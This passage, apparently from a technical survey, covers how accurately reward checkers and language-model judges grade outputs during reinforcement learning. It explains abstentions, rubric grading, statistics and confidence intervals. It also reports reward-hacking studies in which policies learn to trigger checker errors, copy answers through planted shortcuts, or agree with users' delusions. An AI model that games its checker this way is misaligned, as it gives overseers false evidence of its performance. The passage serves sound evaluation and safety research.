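Sun and colleagues count abstentions as rejections and separately report the share of runs decided and the accuracy on those runs. Under the rules of Yin and colleagues' benchmark of agent-written checkers, abstentions would count as errors. A simpler checker, for which the same language model wrote one program per task, never abstained and had a J of 0.52 on the same runs. VeriCUA therefore beats it when abstentions count as rejections and loses to it when they count as errors.

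As with crashes, how to count abstentions depends on what the training code does with them. If it gives no reward after an abstention, the first row applies, and about a quarter of all successful runs go unrewarded. If it drops the run, the second row applies, but the developer also spends compute on runs that don't train the policy. To compare the second row fairly with a checker that decides every case, an evaluator should score that checker on the same 282 runs, because VeriCUA may have abstained on the hardest runs.

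Abstentions can also show what evidence a checker lacks. On 74 runs from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, VeriCUA decided 45% of cases when it could only look at the interface and 82% when it could also read files and databases. Recall rose from 58% to 88%, while false positives stayed at 3 of 41. Nearly all the successes it missed in either setting were abstentions, so better access to evidence helped more than better judgment could have. But deciding more cases on evidence doesn't always improve accuracy. For recorded WebArena runs, VeriCUA falls back on a quick first judgment when the evidence is insufficient. Adding text descriptions of the pages to the screenshots let it decide 75% of cases without this fallback, up from 33%, but overall accuracy stayed at 80.0%.

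One-sided correction is also a problem when VeriCUA is used to check the official labels. In a separate set of 814 recorded runs, its verdict differed from the label on 81. A model from another family reviewed those 81 runs without seeing either verdict, and its judgment matched VeriCUA's on 51, the label on 20 and neither on 10. Because the verdicts were hidden, the reviewer could not simply follow VeriCUA, but it checked only the labels that VeriCUA disputed.

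Sun and colleagues also report that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld were successes that the official checker had missed. Correcting those 18 labels would lower the false positive rate from 14% to about 5% and raise recall from 71% to 74%. But Dong and colleagues found that 14% of OSWorld's failure verdicts were missed successes. At that rate, the 201 official failures would include about 28 successes, 10 of which VeriCUA had also missed. Correcting those 10 labels as well would bring its recall down to 70%.

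## Rubric graders, and whether their accuracy predicts training results

Many answers are partly good, unlike a web agent's task, which is either completed or not. An answer to a medical question, for example, can give the right advice but leave out the warning signs. Developers grade such answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Each answer therefore gets many verdicts, and the grader's accuracy is measured per criterion. Researchers have trained policies with a dozen rubric graders and compared the results, which gives some evidence on whether a more accurate grader trains a better policy.

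### From verdicts to a reward

HealthBench, a 2025 collection of medical conversations with rubrics, gives every criterion a weight w. Desirable features have positive weights and harmful ones have negative weights. For each criterion, the grader returns v = 1 if the answer meets it and v = 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

reward = (sum of w · v over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives its graders an example in which a user asks whether to go to the hospital if unconscious, and the answer says to stay at home. One criterion gives 10 points for sending the user to the hospital, and another deducts 5 for inaccurate information. The answer earns none of the 10 points and loses the 5, so its reward is −5/10 = −0.5.

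Negative weights make the term "false positive" misleading. Plesner and colleagues treat "met" as the positive class, so a grader that wrongly marks "contains inaccurate information" as met produces a false positive that lowers the reward. A high false positive rate therefore doesn't always mean that the grader is too generous. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reversing the verdicts on negative criteria before counting errors, so that every false positive raises the reward.

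Precision and recall also don't account for the weights. In the example, a mistake about the hospital changes the reward by 1.0 and a mistake about the inaccurate information changes it by 0.5, but each counts as one error.

### Wrong verdicts and wrong criteria

A grader may misread an answer, or it may correctly apply a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. For example, if a rubric gives points for every possible diagnosis an answer mentions, a perfectly accurate grader will reward a policy for listing twenty.

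A labelled set of verdicts measures only the grader's misreadings of the criteria, because the annotators apply the same criteria. To find faulty criteria, an evaluator needs a judgment of the whole answer from someone who doesn't use the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both kinds of test and uses the majority vote of a panel of models as the reference for single verdicts. Gupta and Joshi put a weak judge's false positives at 10.3% and its false negatives at 6.8% on medical rubrics, and at 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics.

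Even with a strong grader, training did not clearly improve the answers. Judge models that did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. More accurate grading would not have fixed this. The judge models have biases, though, so human reviewers should compare a sample of the answers before a developer blames the rubric.

Gupta and Joshi cite two other experiments on rubric quality. In one, policies scored 32.0 on HealthBench when the rubric writers had no reference answer and 35.9 when they had one. In the other, reversing a rubric's meaning lowered a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out some criteria lowered it much less.

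### Accuracy by type of criterion

HealthBench includes a test set for its grader, with 29,511 judgments labeled by physicians, according to *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models. The model Gemma-4-31B has a macro F1 of 0.698 on this set, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with "met" as the positive class and one with "not met". A coin toss gets at most 0.50, so 0.698 is less than halfway from chance to a perfect score. Physicians evidently often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, so a model can match them without being very accurate. The grader also shifts scores up or down by different amounts for different types of criterion.

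In a smaller audit in *MeditronFO*, two models agreed with a clinician less on factual errors than on general quality. All three judged the same 60 items of medical training data. On general quality, the models agreed moderately well with the clinician, with weighted kappas of 0.61 and 0.47. On factual errors, the kappas were 0.23 and 0.29, and each model found only three of the six items the clinician had flagged. Six errors are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result shows that a model can agree with a clinician on general quality and still miss factual errors.

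Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, built different types of criterion into the rubric itself. Agents had to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, and the rubrics contain 8,316 separate criteria of three types:

- **Code development:** the source code appears to implement a requirement correctly.
- **Execution:** a particular step actually ran.
- **Result match:** the output supports a particular result from the paper.

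The judge sees the outputs but not the source code when it grades a result match, and the reverse when it grades code development. A judge could be good at reading code and poor at interpreting results, so Starace and colleagues report F1 for each type as well as overall.

JudgeEval, a test set for judges, consists of expert-graded attempts to reproduce five papers. Random verdicts have an overall F1 of 0.49, GPT-4o has 0.73, and the best judges have 0.83 to 0.84. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current judges perform. The set covers only five papers because grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours. As with the search items in AJ-Bench, mistakes on the same paper may be correlated.

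### Twelve graders and the policies they trained

Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as graders and used 12 of them to train policies on HealthBench. They also trained policies with eight graders on financial tasks and seven on legal tasks from the PRBench benchmark. The main policy was Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and on HealthBench they also trained smaller versions.

The reference graders were also models: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They judged one criterion at a time, while the training graders judged up to three at once with less reasoning. Their verdicts supplied both the labels for measuring the training graders and the final scores of the trained policies. Two people reviewed 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no mistakes, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The reviewers also saw Claude's verdicts instead of labelling blind. All three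 reference graders agreed on 81.5% of 454 criteria from 40 tasks.

The next table gives the results for the mixed set of HealthBench tasks and the 8-billion-parameter policy. The published figures imply that answers met about 38% of the criteria, which makes it possible to calculate J. The untrained policy scored 0.33.

| Training grader | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | J | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
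| Gemma 4 31B | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 flash preview | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
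| Grok 4.20 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 4 small | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Graders with a higher F1 did not consistently produce better policies. Grok 4.20 had an F1 of 0.71 and produced the best policy, while GPT oss 20B had an F1 of 0.81 and produced one of the worst. On the financial tasks, six of the eight policies scored 0.45 or 0.46, although their graders' F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.80.

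The measures did identify the weakest grader, LFM2 24B. Its F1 is below the 0.55 that a grader would get by marking every criterion as met. The policy trained with it was barely better than the untrained one. The smallest policy did much worse with this grader. Its score fell from 0.29 to 0.03 as its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one.

No measure predicted the failure of Qwen3 8B as a grader. Its F1 equals that of Gemma 4 26B, but the policy trained with it ended far below the untrained model. Smaller policies trained with it also collapsed, so a preference for its own answers can't be the whole explanation. During screening, it failed to return a verdict on 8.2% of the criteria, but Plesner and colleagues did not establish the cause of the collapse.

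Many of the smaller differences in policy score may be due to chance, because each grader was used in only one training run. The score comes from 140 tasks, and if scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.25, its standard error is about 0.026. The references also limit how precisely the best graders can be ranked. Their agreement with each other corresponds to an F1 of roughly 0.80 to 0.89, a range that includes Gemma 4 31B's F1 of 0.83.

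On the financial and legal tasks, answers grew to an average of about 4,900 tokens, close to the 5,000-token limit, which cut off between 35% and 96% of answers by the end of training. GPT oss 120B had a good F1 of 0.76 on the financial tasks, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.38. The share of truncated answers in that run rose from 9% to 96%, so the low score may be due more to answer length than to wrong verdicts.

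Plesner and colleagues also calculated how much of the difference between policies each measure accounted for. When they excluded Qwen3 8B as a grader, accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation associated with the choice of grader, and F1 for 47%. When they included that grader but analyzed only the 8-billion-parameter policy, no measure accounted for more than about 10%.

The graders' costs varied far more than the scores of the policies trained with them. Gemma 4 26B costs about $0.45 per 1,000 HealthBench tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average 0.010 below the best policy in each comparison. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they didn't train any policy with a reference grader, so an expensive grader might have produced better policies.

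These results support using F1 or J to discard very weak graders, but not to choose between two reasonably good ones whose F1 differs by a few points.

### How J scales the learning signal

The relationship is weak partly because some grading mistakes have no effect on training. If a grader wrongly marks all eight answers to a prompt as meeting the same criterion, every reward rises by the same amount and no advantage changes, but F1 still counts all eight mistakes.

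When errors are random, meaning that their probability depends only on whether the output is correct, the effect on training follows from a short calculation. Let r be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct output earns the reward with probability TPR and an incorrect one with probability FPR, so

expected reward = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · r = FPR + J · r

If a share x of the group is correct, the expected group average is FPR + J·x. Subtracting it gives the expected advantages:

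- correct output: J · (1 − x)
- incorrect output: −J · x

A perfect checker would give 1 − x and −x. Random errors therefore multiply the whole learning signal by J.

The same holds for a rubric if the grader has the same error rates on every criterion. The expected reward is J times the true reward plus a constant for the prompt, and subtracting the group average removes that constant. If the error rates differ, the grader in effect multiplies each criterion's weight by its J on that criterion. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to politeness and correct drug dosage, and the grader has a J of 0.9 on politeness and 0.3 on dosage. The policy then learns as if politeness mattered three times as much. This is a strong reason to report accuracy by type of criterion.

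The code generation experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). Rad and colleagues added random errors to a checker for Python programs, trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 1,410 steps and repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the problems.

| FPR | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
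|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The policy improved when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when it was negative. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that random errors only slow learning if J is positive. Training with J = 0.5 should take about twice as long as with a perfect checker. The experiment was too short to confirm this, because none of the runs with errors caught up. The theory also predicts that errors lower the final accuracy if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

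Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi review also suggest that random errors often do limited damage. In one, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2) lowered a model's final score on a math test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed (J = 0.4), so a positive J does not guarantee that training will succeed.

### Whether false positives cost more at equal J

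In Rad and colleagues' experiment at J = 0.3, the policy did worse with false positives than with false negatives. They cite their formulas for late training as support, but those formulas predict faster progress when there are no false negatives. The difference is easier to explain by what happens early in training.

Because standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect outputs also depends on q, the share of all outputs that the checker accepts:

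gap = J / √(q(1 − q))

| Share of outputs that are correct | Gap with only false negatives (J = 0.3) | Gap with only false positives (J = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 87% | 0.68 | 1.55 |

False positives weaken the signal more than false negatives when few outputs are correct, as in this experiment, and less when most are correct. The formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the difference at 13% is smaller but in the same direction.

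The results in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. The team trained two models on arithmetic problems, where accuracy rises quickly. With random errors at J = 0.5, one model finished at 87.4% with false positives and 80.0% with false negatives, and the other at 82.2% with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives. The claim that false positives do more harm at equal J is therefore well supported only for hard tasks, and neither team set out to test the role of the base rate.

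### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real checkers often make systematic errors, which depend on something in the question or the output. Egashira and colleagues built such errors into an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They always knew the right answer, so they could track the policy's true accuracy throughout training.

| Error in the checker | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
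|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers that are less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a harmless word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a word tied to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the policies learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected. With systematic false positives, both policies learned to trigger the error, so nearly every output earned the reward and little signal was left to improve the arithmetic. Accuracy plateaued when the trigger word was harmless. With the other trigger word, both policies also adopted the habit that went with it and could no longer solve the problems.

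The false positive rate at the start of training doesn't predict these outcomes. Suppose a checker is perfect except that it accepts any output containing a certain phrase. If 2% of wrong outputs contain the phrase, its false positive rate is 2% and its J is 0.98. Once every output contains the phrase, its false positive rate is 100% and its J is 0. Egashira and colleagues also found that accepting near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, led to less accurate policies than accepting both, even though the checker's initial false positive rate was lower.

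How often the trigger appears in the policy's outputs before training and its conditional advantage were more informative. Conditional advantage measures whether outputs with the trigger are right more or less often than other outputs. Egashira and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 51 three-word phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rarer phrases that went with wrong answers usually did no harm, because the policy stopped using them before it could exploit them.

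The same error can therefore ruin training for one policy and leave another unaffected. The word that made both models collapse had no effect on a third model, which never produced it during training. The effect also depends on how consistently the checker makes the error. When it accepted that word only half the time, the policies no longer exploited it.

Evidence from real graders is less clear-cut but broadly agrees. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge whose errors caused collapse in 5 of 10 otherwise similar runs. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps. The survey of 58 studies mainly concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. An evaluator who finds several false positives with a common feature should therefore measure how often the policy produces that feature and whether it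 occurs with right or wrong answers.

### Why a test set ages

A checker can become less accurate during training even if the policy never learns to exploit it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve the same problems and judge each other's answers without seeing the reference answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. For a fair comparison, they used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once.

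Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. A weak model may contradict itself, while a strong one may miss a case early and then reason consistently to the wrong answer. J equals TPR + TNR − 1, so it can't exceed the true negative rate (TNR) and was at most 0.17 on the stronger model's answers.

Label errors may account for a small part of this 51-point drop. If a model is right 95% of the time and 1% of its correct answers are mislabeled as incorrect, about 16% of the answers labeled incorrect are actually correct, which is too few to explain a drop that large.

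Precision can rise while a checker's true negative rate falls. Suppose the base rate goes from 30% to 80%, the checker's recall from 90% to 100%, and its true negative rate from 68% to 17%. Precision then rises from 55% to 83%, and a developer who watched only precision would think the checker had improved.

The experiment compared different models rather than one policy over time, and a checker with a reference answer should be harder to mislead. Gupta and Joshi call the extension to such checkers a hypothesis. The evidence for rubrics is more direct. In the work on reward hacking described above, the share of newly credited criteria that the weak medical judge credited wrongly rose from 39% at first to 65% later in training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Part of the weak judge's rise could occur even if its error rates stayed constant, because a policy that has already made the easy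 improvements has fewer real ones left.

A checker's error rates also depend on how hard the problems are. Zhou and colleagues' judges recognised correct answers less reliably on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Recall can therefore fall if a developer moves to harder problems as the policy improves.

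A test set built from early outputs therefore measures the checker's performance less accurately as training goes on. A developer can label a small new sample from the current policy and problem mix, and run the checker on both this sample and the old set. If the results on the old set stay the same while those on the new sample get worse, the outputs have changed. If the results on the old set change too, the checker itself has changed, for example because a provider has updated its model.

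## Judges of reward hacking validated on a few dozen items

A developer who suspects that a policy is exploiting its checker, a behaviour known as reward hacking, can have another language model read the policy's outputs and flag those that game the task. Such judges also make mistakes. Two 2026 papers compared their judges with human labels, one on 120 items in eight categories and the other on 31 items. Both samples are too small to estimate an error rate precisely, and the way the researchers chose and counted the items further limits the conclusions.

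### Eight categories of fifteen items

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, rewarded a model for misbehaving in three settings. In the first, it had to give the wrong answer that a hint pointed to, and in the second, it had to agree with the delusions of users who trust AI. In the third, it had to link words into a chain, and a grader was more likely to accept the chain if the model left out the self-criticism the user had asked for. The model learned either through reinforcement learning or from instructions that another model kept rewriting to raise the reward. Language-model judges then decided whether a response was a hack and whether the instructions or the model's reasoning stated the hack openly.

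For each of eight combinations of judge and setting, two people labelled 15 items using the judge's rubric, without seeing its verdicts. Positives are hacks or open statements of them, so recall is the share of these that the judge finds. The fractions below follow from the published numbers of positives and agreements, and count each item twice, once for each annotator.

| Text judged | Setting | Positives (annotator 1, annotator 2) | Recall | Precision |
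|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hints | 15, 15 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Instructions | Delusions | 11, 11 | 16/22 | 16/16 |
| Instructions | Word chains | 8, 7 | 15/15 | 15/18 |
| Reasoning | Hints | 12, 11 | 23/23 | 23/26 |
| Reasoning | Delusions | 1, 4 | 2/5 | 2/4 |
| Reasoning | Word chains | 0, 0 | no positives | none flagged |
| Responses | Delusions | 7, 7 | 9/14 | 9/12 |
| Responses | Word chains | 8, 8 | 12/16 | 12/12 |
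| All | | 62, 63 | 107/125 = 0.86 | 107/118 = 0.91 |

Recall varies widely across the pooled rows. It is 100% in three rows and between 40% and 75% in four others. For the two judges that decide whether a response is a hack, recall is 70% (21 of 30).

Pooling also inflates the judges' scores because the rows differ. Even a useless judge that gave every item in a row the same verdict, whichever fit that row best, would agree with the annotators on 177 of the 240 comparisons, with a pooled precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.73. The real judges agreed on 211. Pooling inflates Cohen's kappa in the same way. Kappa is 0.76 for the pooled labels but averages 0.61 over the rows where it can be calculated.

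In some rows, only one of the two kinds of error is possible. Every set of instructions in the hints row was positive, so the judge could not produce a false positive. The word-chain reasoning row has no positives, so it can't be used to measure recall.

The design gives a fair estimate of how often people and the judges disagree on items like these, because the annotators worked blind and Biddulph and Carroll sampled items without regard to whether the judge seemed right. The annotators disagreed with each other on 9 items, which account for 9 of the 29 mismatches with the judge. The other 20 come from 10 items on which both annotators contradicted the judge. When the annotators agreed, the judge therefore matched them on 101 of 111 items.

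For the judges of instructions and reasoning, the sample deliberately overrepresents models that hacked less than 60% of the time, which supplied half of the items in each row. When Biddulph and Carroll reweighted the items to match the full data, agreement on reasoning about delusions fell from 83% to 74%. Reweighting corrects for the overrepresentation but adds noise, because a few items can then represent a large part of the data.

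A larger check without human labels found a problem in the same category. Claude Opus 5, at high reasoning effort, rejudged 500 sets of instructions and 500 samples of reasoning. It disagreed with the original judge, GPT-5 at minimal effort, on 4.2% of the instructions and 18.0% of the reasoning. For reasoning in the delusions setting, the rate was 38.5%. These disagreements affect the paper's main result, that instructions reveal hacks more often than reasoning does. If Opus 5 was always right, then for the models that hacked most in the delusions setting, the share of hacks revealed in their reasoning would rise from 0.45 to about 0.75. The instructions would still reveal more, but by a smaller margin. One of the two researchers reviewed eight of the disagreements and sided with Opus 5 on five, but eight cases are far too few to decide which judge is better.

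### Thirty-one hard cases

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave agents small machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task, the test data contain near-copies of training examples, so an agent can copy the answers instead of predicting them. The shortcuts raise the public test score but fail on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged 1,258 runs for reward hacking.

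The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87, but two judges can make the same mistake. To check for this, the team collected 31 blind human annotations, concentrating on difficult cases and especially on runs where the judges disagreed. Excluding six runs where the person or one of the judges answered "unclear", each judge matched the human label on 19 of 25.

The two judges gave the same verdict on 23 of these 25 runs and were right on 18 of them. They disagreed on the other two, and each judge was right on one. Despite the stated focus, disagreements are about as common among these clear cases (8%) as among all runs (6.4%).

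On 5 of 23 runs, a person rejected a verdict the judges shared, so agreement between these judges doesn't guarantee accuracy on difficult runs. But the annotations don't show how often the judges share a mistake on ordinary runs, and Prasad and colleagues call the annotations an audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. The published totals also combine false positives and false negatives, so they don't give precision or recall.

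A sample consisting only of disagreements would be even less informative about overall accuracy. As with the split votes that selected VerifyBench-Hard, the selection fixes the judges' average accuracy, here at 50%, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right. A judge's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = 0.936 × accuracy on agreements + 0.064 × accuracy on disagreements

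Labels on disagreements alone aren't enough to determine a judge's overall accuracy. If a judge is right on half of the disagreements, its overall accuracy is 96% if it is right on 99% of the agreements, but 76% if it is right on only 78% of them, as in the audit of hard cases.

To estimate overall accuracy, an evaluator should sample agreements and disagreements at random and use most of the labels on agreements. If the judge is right on 95% of 100 labelled agreements and 50% of 40 labelled disagreements, the agreements contribute a standard error of about 2 points to the overall figure and the disagreements contribute 0.5 points.

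Disagreements are the right sample for comparing the two judges' accuracy, because the judges score the same on every other run. In this audit, each judge was right in one of the two disagreements, so the comparison doesn't show which is more accurate.

BAITBENCH also has hidden test data as evidence. All the regression runs labelled as reward hacking did worse on the hidden data than on the public test, and the typical gap was far larger than in the other regression runs. But the judges saw the hidden scores before giving their verdicts, so this mainly confirms that they used the evidence they had. Independent validation would need judges who don't see those scores.

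### The Wilson interval

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample. If an evaluator repeated the sampling many times, a good 95% interval would contain the true rate in about 95% of the repetitions. The usual textbook formula uses a normal approximation. For x successes among n items, with p = x/n, it is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) work badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a judge is right on all 15 items, the interval has zero width, as if its accuracy were certain. In simulations with 100 items, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. Bootstrapping, which resamples the items with replacement, did not fix the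 problem.

The Wilson interval behaves much better and is almost as simple. With z = 1.96, it is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(np(1 − p) + z²/4)

The centre is the success rate after adding roughly four imaginary items, half of them successes, because z² is about 3.84. For 13 successes in 15 items, the centre is (13 + 1.92)/(15 + 3.84) = 79%. The second term is 17 points, so the interval runs from 62% to 96%.

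| Result | Observed rate | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 15 | 87% | 69% to 104% | 62% to 96% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 19 of 25 | 76% | 59% to 93% | 57% to 89% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |

The judge of self-criticism in word chains matched each annotator on 13 of 15 items, so its true agreement rate could be anywhere from 62%, which would be poor, to 96%, which would be excellent. The interval for the BAITBENCH result, 19 of 25, accounts only for random sampling among similarly difficult runs, and no formula can correct for how Prasad and colleagues selected those runs.

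Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For 13 of 15, it gives the same 62% to 96%. Their approach also works for F1, which has no Wilson interval because it isn't a simple proportion. The evaluator adds one to each cell of the two-by-two table, draws many sets of true cell shares from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution, and calculates F1 for each draw. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

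In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) uses a similar solution for F1, adding one imaginary item to each cell before bootstrapping. In simulations where 10% of items were positive, this kept coverage close to 95%, while the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% with 100 items or fewer.

### Which items count towards each metric

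The n in these formulas is often much smaller than the size of the test set. For recall, n is the number of positives, so adding a thousand negatives would not narrow its interval. In the row for reasoning about delusions, one annotator labelled only one of 15 items positive, and the other labelled four of 15 positive.

Likewise, the true negative rate depends only on the incorrect outputs. Suppose a reward checker accepts none of 30 incorrect outputs. If its actual false positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰. That chance is about 4% when f = 10%, so the test rules out only rates above roughly 10%. If few of a policy's outputs are correct, a checker with a false positive rate just below 10% would give most of its rewards to incorrect outputs. Ruling out rates above 1% would require about 300 incorrect outputs with no false positives.

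Precision is harder to plan for because its denominator is the number of outputs the checker accepts. The evaluator can choose how many correct and incorrect outputs to include, but not how many the checker accepts. On a set of 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, a checker with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 accepts 50 outputs on average, but anywhere from about 44 to 56 in a particular sample. A stricter checker might accept only 10 outputs from the same set, so its precision would be estimated from just those 10.

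A confidence interval for a checker's precision in training also has to allow for a base rate of reward hacking that differs from the validation set's. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) builds this interval from separate intervals for the true and false positive rates. If each of these has a 95% chance of containing the true rate and the two samples are independent, the chance that both do is 0.95² ≈ 90%.

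Suppose the checker accepted 45 of the 50 correct outputs and 5 of the 50 incorrect ones. The Wilson intervals are 79% to 96% for the true positive rate and 4% to 21% for the false positive rate. Combining the worst values of both, and then the best, gives these ranges for precision:

| Base rate | Estimated precision | Range, at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.79 to 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.71 |

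A test set of 100 outputs gives a useful estimate of the checker's precision at the test set's base rate of correct outputs, but the estimate is very uncertain when only a tenth of the policy's outputs are correct.

### How many labels it takes to separate two components

Anglin calculates how many items are needed for an interval of a given width. The table shows the number of positives needed for a 95% interval around recall, using the Agresti–Coull method, which is closely related to Wilson's.

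| True recall | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval requires up to four times as many positives. If only a quarter of the outputs are positive and the evaluator chooses which ones to label at random, the evaluator needs four times as many labels in total as the table lists.

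Comparing two components takes more labels, because both recalls are uncertain. Suppose a checker's true recall is 90% on mathematics and 80% on tool calls, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of positives needed in each component is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 50 positives in each component, the chance of detecting this difference is only about 30%. Telling 90% from 85% would take about 680 positives in each.

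Comparing two checkers on the same outputs takes fewer labels than comparing them on separate samples, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose one checker has a recall of 90% and the other 80%. Only the better checker is right on 12% of the correct outputs, and only the worse one is right on 2%. The variance of the difference is then 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13 per output, compared with 0.25 for separate samples. About 100 correct outputs are enough to detect this difference. Two components contain different outputs, so a comparison between them can't be paired this way.

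The chance of a misleading result also grows with the number of results. If a report gives eight independent 95% intervals, the chance that all eight contain their true values is 0.95⁸ = 66%. Comparing every pair of eight components takes 28 tests, which would produce between one and two false differences on average even if all the true rates were equal. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of intervals. With eight intervals, each then needs a confidence level of 99.4%, and the interval for 13 of 15 widens from 62–96% to 51–98%.

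Picking the best of many checkers also tends to overstate its recall. If 20 checkers all have a true recall of 85% and each judges a separate sample of 50 correct outputs, the highest score will average about 94% by luck. The evaluator should measure the chosen checker again on new outputs before reporting its recall.

### Several outputs from one task

All the calculations above assume independent items, but the 240 comparisons by Biddulph and Carroll include each item twice. When one annotator disagreed with the judge on an item, the other often did too, and the counts imply a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for effective sample size from the section on AJ-Bench, the 240 comparisons are equivalent to about 240/1.65 = 146 independent ones. Applying the same correction to the pooled recall of 0.86 widens its interval from 78–91% to about 76–92%.

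Several outputs from one task can distort an interval far more. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score between samples was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants from each of 10 templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent had nearly the same width in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%.

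Clustering did much less harm on SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects. Estimates from 40 tasks in two projects had a standard deviation about 25% higher than estimates from 40 random tasks, so the clustered sample was about as informative as 26 random tasks. The correlation within a project was about 0.04, compared with 0.74 within a template.

Qiu measured models' scores, not checkers' mistakes, so an evaluator shouldn't use either number directly. The correlation would be close to 1 for the agent-written programs described earlier, which usually accept all of a task's correct solutions or none.

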